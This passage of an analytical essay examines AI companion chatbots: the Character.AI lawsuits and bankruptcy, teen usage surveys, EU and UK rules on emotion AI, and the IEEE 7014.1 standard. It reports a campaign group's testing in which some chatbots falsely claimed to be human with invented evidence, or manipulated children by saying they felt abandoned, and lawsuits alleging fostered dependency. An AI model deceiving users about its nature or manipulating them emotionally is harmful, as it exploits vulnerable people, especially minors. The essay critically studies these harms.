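The suit alleged that the company lacked safeguards to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that this relationship made him withdraw from his family. It also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle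 lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

Bakir and McStay (2025), in *Move fast and break people?*, examined the platform's design alongside the lawsuit. They found that users can struggle to separate roleplay from real life, and that the company let unconstrained models perform "edgy" characters. They also saw risks that users would become detached from reality, and that humanlike cues and emulated empathy would confuse them. One can assess these criticisms of the product without knowing what caused a particular death. Roleplay works because the character stays in role. But a teenager who mentions self-harm during a story may be writing fiction or asking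 for help, and a character that never leaves its role will answer both the same way.

Researchers for ParentsTogether Action (2025), a campaign group, used chatbot accounts registered to fictional children and logged 173 instances of what they classed as emotional manipulation and addiction. Some chatbots generated messages saying that they were real humans, with invented evidence, or that they had felt abandoned while the child was away. Because the researchers were looking for faults, their findings can show what a product is capable of, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

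Bakir and McStay accept that companions may have benefits, and they recommend design and governance changes that balance innovation with users' safety. McStay's 2026 article includes some measures that would address the faults they found. Companies could remind users during long sessions that the system has only weak empathy, look for early signs of dependency, and steer distressed users towards human help. Character.ai took a blunter approach in October 2025, when it announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s and introduced age checks. Lawyers for the families worried about how suddenly losing access would affect young people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

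Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also mentions legal troubles. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence about whether the product was harmful.

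In early December a firm named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai at auction for over $32 million, and Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Both sales await a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the service running and will receive no accounts or data of users under 18. Even so, what adults confided would pass to the new owner along with the software, whereas a friend who goes bankrupt does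 not have to hand over what people told them.

### What British teenagers reported

Character.ai is an extreme case, and McStay and Bakir wanted to know what ordinary use looks like. For *Do AI Companions Understand?* (2026), a polling company surveyed 1,009 people aged 13 to 18 across the UK who used AI companions, in November 2025. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, used by 78%. The most common reason for using a companion was to get advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%, although romance is the stated target of a British plan to restrict companion chatbots for under-18s.

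The survey's percentages describe only teenagers who had used an AI companion. The pollsters screened 1,279 teenagers and excluded 270 who had not used one, leaving 1,009 respondents. McStay's figure that 79% of all UK teenagers have used a companion comes from this screening. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* reports that 52% of users had confided something important or serious to an AI at least once, which is about 41% of everyone screened.

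The 79% figure also depends on a broad definition of "companion", so it does not mean that four in five teenagers have an artificial friend. A teenager who sometimes asks ChatGPT for advice about a friend may count alongside one who talks to the same character every night. McStay has a sound reason for defining the term broadly, because a rule that covered only dedicated apps would miss most of the conversations in which teenagers confide in AI.

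Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found similarly widespread use in a national survey of people aged 13 to 17, described in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The two surveys asked different questions, often of different groups, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| | UK, ages 13–18 | US, ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|
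| Have ever used a companion | 79% of those screened | 72% of teenagers |
| Regular use | A third of users, on most days | Over half of teenagers, at least a few times a month |
| Serious matters | 52% of users have confided in an AI | About a third of users have chosen AI over people |
| AI conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends | 56% of users | About a third of teenagers |
| Trust in AI's advice | 53% of users trust it, 13% distrust it | Half of teenagers distrust it |

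The two organisations draw very different conclusions. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, speaks of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines", and his organisation supports a ban for minors. Yet in its own survey, 80% of teenagers put real friendships first. In the British survey, 67% of users said AI had no effect on their friendships, 26% said it was helping them make more friends, and 7% said it was replacing some of their friendships. McStay describes this 7% as withdrawing into relationships with AI, which is a stronger claim than their answer supports.

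The answers about machine minds are the most directly relevant to emulated empathy. While 56% of users said that AI companions can think or understand, 77% said that AI companions cannot feel. McStay infers that teenagers treat companions as "intentional agents". Some may, but a pupil who says that ChatGPT understands may only mean that it grasps the question.

McStay also argues that the real harm is confusion rather than romance. Most of these teenagers, however, reject the idea that the system feels something for them, which is the belief that emulated empathy encourages. His argument then depends on the minority who don't reject it, or on the possibility that a display of care affects people who know it is a display. This is plausible, since people cry at films they know are fiction, but asking teenagers what they believe can't test it.

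### Does the evidence justify the alarm?

Surveys like these cannot establish whether companions do harm. Each covers a single moment and doesn't record what the same teenagers were like before they started using companions. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already alone. Teenagers may also fail to notice a gradual change in themselves. The same limits apply to the positive findings, since the 26% who credit AI with new friendships could be mistaken too.

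In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that most people do not form emotional relationships with work-focused tools such as ChatGPT. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* reports that, for a subset who do, heavy use was correlated with loneliness, less socialising and emotional dependence. Heavy use could be a cause of these problems or a result of them.

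Outages offer a rare chance to see how people react when they lose access for reasons unrelated to them. Britain's AI Security Institute found many posts showing signs of withdrawal on an online forum about Character.ai whenever the site went down, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. That is better evidence of attachment than a survey answer. But people who post there are probably among the keenest users, and they can miss a service without being harmed by it.

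Sceptics think the public is more alarmed than the evidence warrants. The Center for the Digital Future's *Move fast and kill kids* calls the Setzer case heart-wrenching but denies that Character.ai is a statistically meaningful threat to young people compared with other platforms. It still suggests that a victory for the family might make technology companies more accountable. Bakir also warns against "defaulting to moral panic" while supporting efforts to prevent extreme cases.

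The sceptics are right about typical use, where most teenagers report little effect and no study has shown widespread damage. Their case is weaker on rare, severe harm. A survey of a thousand people would probably miss an outcome that affected one user in ten thousand, but at that rate it would still affect hundreds of people among millions of users. The lack of proof also does not justify a chatbot claiming to be human when a child asks.

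Bakir wants research that follows teenagers over time. A study that began before they first used a companion chatbot could establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. It would have to recruit them young, because only 270 of the 1,279 teenagers screened in 2025 had never used one.

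## How does McStay want these systems governed?

McStay wants binding law to set limits, and technical standards to specify how developers should stay within them. Such standards are soft law, guidance that is not binding until a law, regulator or contract requires it. His argument for them starts from a gap in the EU's 2024 AI Act.

### What the AI Act covers

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited companies from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It exempts medical and safety uses, and the recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives therapy as an example. DataGuidance, a legal research service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority considers emotion recognition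 outside work and education high-risk, meaning it is legal but carries extra duties.

The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists tracking call-centre employees' emotions by webcam and voice as a banned use. An employer can't avoid the ban just because the software doesn't identify anyone. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the ban in education, explains that the AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader than GDPR's and doesn't require unique identification. This closes part of the loophole that McStay found in GDPR. The data must still be personal, however, so lawyers can still disagree about whether the definition covers data from a poster that only counts smiles.

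Suppose one of these employees types to the company's support chatbot, "I cried in the car park again." The chatbot replies kindly and suggests a day off. The ban would not apply even if the chatbot recorded her as "distressed" and told her manager, because words are not biometric data. Data protection law or the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation might apply. The Act is therefore stricter about the webcam's reading than the chatbot's, even though the chatbot's is probably more accurate and she may have meant it to stay private.

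This follows partly from the reasons for the ban. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) quotes the Act's concern about the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability", which closely matches Barrett's criticism of facial coding. The same recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. That reason would still hold if the science improved, and it would apply equally to the chatbot.

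The boundaries are uncertain even for cameras. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the definition includes intentions while the ban mentions only emotions, so software that predicts from a worker's face that she plans to resign might be legal. The German guidance treats monitoring students' attention as banned, although attention is not obviously an emotion. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude merely observing an expression, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). An office door that opens when staff smile, like the one in Beijing, might then be lawful in Europe if its maker never claimed that smiling staff were happy.

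### Empathy that nobody designed

McStay and Bakir argue in *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) that the Act's definition rests on criticism of emotion recognition as reductive and physiognomic. That criticism fits software that matches a face to a label such as "anger", but newer systems may respond to emotion without labelling it. Some are designed to empathise. In others the empathy is "unintentional", or incidental to how the system works. For example, a language model can pick up a gentle manner from the human conversations it learns from, even if its developers didn't build a component to detect grief or decide that the product should offer comfort.

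The legal question is harder for voice assistants. Suppose an assistant turns recorded speech directly into a spoken reply, and speaks more slowly and softly when a caller's voice shakes. A voice can supply biometric data, so the exemption for text no longer helps the company. But according to Technology's Legal Edge, identifying an emotion involves comparing biometric data with an emotion the system has already defined. The company could argue that its assistant has no such category and was never meant to detect distress. A regulator could reply that the softer voice proves the assistant inferred distress, whatever its engineers call the process. Both readings are plausible, which leaves a hospital or school that wants to buy the assistant unsure which is right.

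McStay and Bakir also expect a "more dynamic" version of the physiognomic critique to apply to these systems. A voice assistant that never labels anyone as angry might still give more guarded responses to some accents than to others. Rhue found bias in Microsoft's and Face++'s software by checking the labels it assigned, but an auditor could not do the same here because there would be no labels.

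McStay and Bakir conclude that soft law can complement binding law where the criticism is subtle but significant, where guidance has to anticipate new products, and where developers need detailed recommendations. They have research ethics committees particularly in mind. A committee reviewing a trial of the voice assistant could use a list of questions about dependency and deception, but would learn little from a definition built around labels.

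The EU could close the gap without soft law by amending the definition to include any AI that responds to emotion. But that would cover almost every chatbot, including one that apologises when a customer complains. The law would then need rules that distinguish an apology from an attempt to make someone dependent, and McStay thinks standards can provide that kind of detail. In his other 2025 paper on the subject, he argues for combining soft law with regulatory safeguards.

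### The two IEEE standards

IEEE 7014-2024 applies to any system that can identify, quantify, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states, including classroom cameras and AI companions. IEEE says the standard is meant to maximise human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. The record in AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7014-2024* (2024) runs from June 2019 to June 2024. ChatGPT was released during that period, so the most widely used empathic machines appeared while the committee was still writing the standard.

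McStay chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1-2026, which extends that standard to AI partners. In an introduction to the project for IEEE, McStay describes its subject as general-purpose AI that emulates empathy and that people use as a partner for productivity, companionship, entertainment or advice. A camera that only codes facial expressions is not covered. A general chatbot is covered if it emulates empathy and its maker markets it as an assistant, so a company can't avoid the recommendations simply by not calling its product a companion.

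The project won approval in March 2024, and the standards board approved the finished text on 12 February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). IEEE published it in June. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* puts the working group at around 70 people from many countries and disciplines. According to IEEE, anyone could join, and the group met by conference call for 90 minutes a month and worked by consensus. Open membership lets in critics as well as companies, though it favours people who have time to attend. Consensus tends to produce wording that nobody strongly opposes.

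The 29 recommendations apply from a product's first concept to its decommissioning. Their main subjects fall into five groups.

| Theme | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Telling people that they are talking to a machine; deceptive imitation of real people; overstating what a system understands |
| Influence | Manipulation, nudging, flattery, design that exploits emotion to prolong use |
| Relationships | Emotional dependency; unhealthy relationships; intimate and sexual interaction, including consent, age checks and deepfakes |
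| Vulnerable people | Children; mental health crises; grief and "ghostbots", which imitate the dead |
| Data and responsibility | Privacy, duties of loyalty to the user, bias, cultural fairness |

### From sign-up to crisis

Suppose a company sells a general assistant with a warm manner, and a 16-year-old signs up for help with chemistry. Under the remedies that McStay draws from the standard, the company would tell him at the start that the assistant has only weak empathy, meaning that it can respond to his mood but does not feel anything. A few months later, he is talking to it every night about his parents' divorce. The assistant would repeat the explanation during these long sessions, and the company would label its supportive replies on screen as simulated. The company would also look for early signs of dependency, perhaps longer sessions late at night or remarks about avoiding his friends.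 If he became distressed, the assistant would steer him towards human help, such as a relative, a school counsellor or a helpline.

The explanation at the start is easy for the company to provide, and it tells him something true that he can remember later. Repeating it is harder to justify. A reminder is meant to correct a false belief, but most of the British teenagers in McStay and Bakir's survey already believed that AI cannot feel. A boy who knows this may be attached to the assistant anyway, because it is patient and always available. He might also be hurt to read, while confiding something, that the assistant does not care. Researchers could test the reminders by showing them to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' beliefs, hours of use and loneliness some months later.

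Changing how a product behaves by default may do more than informing people about it. Ofcom tested protective default settings on a mock social media platform, and 95% of participants in each age group (13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adults) still had them on at the end. People may behave differently on a real platform, and the experiment did not involve AI companions. But it suggests that a company worried about late-night dependency could start by having the assistant end long sessions unless the user chooses otherwise.

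The standard's recommendation to detect dependency conflicts with its recommendation to respect intimate data, because the company must track the boy's habits and what he confides for weeks to notice that he is withdrawing from his friends. McStay made a similar complaint about cameras, which need more surveillance to become more accurate. Analysing the conversations on the boy's own device would reduce the privacy risk, but the company would still be deciding when one of its most loyal customers uses the product too much.

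### Britain's search for a definition

On 15 June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbots designed for sexual relationships or roleplay. According to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, added that other chatbot apps would have to restrict "intimate functionalities". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology interprets this narrowly in its progress statement on the plan, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Under the plan, children could still use general chatbots, and users would have to prove they were over 18 only to reach features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

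McStay responded in July that nobody had yet defined an intimate functionality, and that both obvious definitions fail. If the term means sexual roleplay, the rule won't cover a teenager's use of ChatGPT as a confidant, which is much more common. If it means "companionship" or "emotional support", legislators will have to define empathic design in a statute, and a well-funded developer will argue that its product falls just outside the definition. McStay proposes defining the intimate functionality as the gap between a system's appearing to care and actually caring. Regulators could then take their terms from IEEE 7014.1 instead of writing new ones.

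Reinecke, Lyreskog and two other researchers on young people's digital wellbeing also think the government chose the wrong priority. They welcomed its attention to AI, but the title of their article, *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, adds that "Young people have bigger worries about AI." However, McStay's evidence concerns how often teenagers use AI for romance, not how badly a sexual conversation with a chatbot might affect a 13-year-old. More than 80% of respondents to the full consultation raised explicit content or sexual discussions, and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse imagery, compared some companions' behaviour to grooming. The narrow rule addresses a real harm, even if it doesn't cover most cases of teenagers confiding in AI.

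McStay's own definition is also broad, so a regulator that adopted it would still have to decide how much warmth is too much. Legislators could instead prohibit particular claims. McStay quotes the government's product-safety guidance for education, which already warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood". A law could forbid any chatbot from telling a child that it is human, that it loves them, or that nobody else understands them. Such a law would cover both ChatGPT and Character.ai without defining empathy. It would miss subtler methods, such as a well-timed question that keeps a lonely child talking, for which detailed standards would be more useful.

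The government went part of the way in DSIT's July response to the consultation, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Particular risks where chatbots mimic friendship were seen by 80% of respondents to the full consultation and 68% of respondents aged 16 to 21. The government committed to compulsory breaks for all under-18s who use chatbots, and experts will advise on their length and frequency. It also promised action on harmful mental health advice, which could include banning children from certain services. Chatbots for business or customer service will be exempt, and later regulations will define which other chatbots the rules cover.

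These breaks apply to more than sexual content, so they meet part of McStay's objection. They limit how long a child talks to a chatbot, but not what the chatbot can claim. After a ten-minute break, a companion chatbot could still tell a girl how much it missed her. The response's chatbot section does not mention the IEEE standard, and "intimate functionality" still has no legal definition.

In its *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, the UK government promises the first regulations, on social media, before the end of the year and changes from spring 2027. In the July response, it promises further regulations within a year of publication.

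On 24 November, Ofcom published research on chatbot use and a discussion paper on companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026). It found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to. McStay and Bakir's figure of 79% is far higher, largely because they define a companion more broadly. The definition used in a law would therefore determine whether it concerned most teenagers or only the fairly small minority of children who seek company from AI.

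### California and New York

Two American states already have binding rules. California's SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", defined by their capacity to meet a user's social needs. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break. New York's AI companion law requires reminders for users of every age. McStay describes these as reminders that the program cannot feel human emotion, and calls the rule "an emulated-empathy disclosure in all but name".

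| | Britain (planned) | California | New York | IEEE 7014.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Under-18s | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | All users | All users, with special care for children |
| Reminders or breaks | Compulsory breaks, interval undecided | Reminder and suggested break every three hours for known minors | Reminder at the start and every three hours | Explanation at the start, repeated in long sessions |
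| Users in distress | Action on harmful advice, details undecided | Operator must have a crisis protocol | Operator must have a crisis protocol | Steer users towards human help |
| Enforcement | Ofcom | Injured users can sue | State attorney general | None |

Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* finds that Britain, California and New York generally regulate specific categories of generated content. The reminders and breaks are exceptions because they govern how a product presents itself and how long people use it. Here the laws have already moved towards McStay's position, but a three-hour interval is lenient on companies. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never reach the second New York reminder, whereas the standard's search for signs of dependency might reveal a pattern across several evenings.

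### Would the standard change what companies do?

IEEE 7014.1 is voluntary and, as a "recommended practice", offers advice rather than requirements. McStay concedes that it will have little effect until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement requirements or compliance guidance. He reported in July that he and his colleagues were briefing parliamentary groups and European regulators. These briefings do not amount to adoption, and neither does the AI Standards Hub's listing of the older standard, because the Hub is a catalogue.

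McStay is also judging his own group's work. He chaired the committee, his lab promotes the resulting standard, and his article presents it as a "ready" answer to the government's difficulty. Consensus among about 70 people limits how far the standard can reflect one person's views. His diagnosis of the British plan doesn't depend on the standard, but his confidence in the remedy deserves more caution. An outside evaluation would compare products that follow the recommendations with similar ones that don't, and measure dependency and confusion in their users.

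The case for binding rules rests mainly on incentives. A company that earns money from long conversations has the least reason to follow advice against prolonging them. If it does follow the advice, its users may leave for a more flattering competitor, whereas a law would bind both companies. McStay first recommended voluntary codes for emotion detection but later supported regulation. Legislation's weakness is enforcement. By June 2026 Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations under Britain's online safety laws and issued just over £4 million in fines, a small sum for the largest technology companies.

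Those who want looser rules object to the bans themselves. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that age verification and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without targeting its risks. This objection has some merit when applied to a ban on children using general chatbots, which the British government also wants to avoid because children use them to learn. It has much less merit when applied to a rule that chatbots must not claim to be human. People who share ITIF's view might also welcome a voluntary standard as a reason not to legislate, which would be the opposite of what McStay intends.

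Courts could give the standard some force even if no regulator adopts it. The Emotional AI Lab presents it to them as evidence of what counts as reasonable design. A family suing over an AI companion could ask why the company ignored published advice on dependency. But the lab also tells companies that the standard helps reduce their legal risk, and a company might follow only the easy recommendations and then cite them in its defence.

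Ofcom offers a more direct route, because a service that follows its codes of practice is treated as meeting the Online Safety Act duties those codes cover. If Ofcom wrote parts of IEEE 7014.1 into a code, companies would have a strong reason to comply with them. But the duties mostly concern illegal and harmful content, and a chatbot's show of affection is usually neither. Ministers would first have to create a duty that covers it, and the chatbot regulations they have promised are the obvious place for it.
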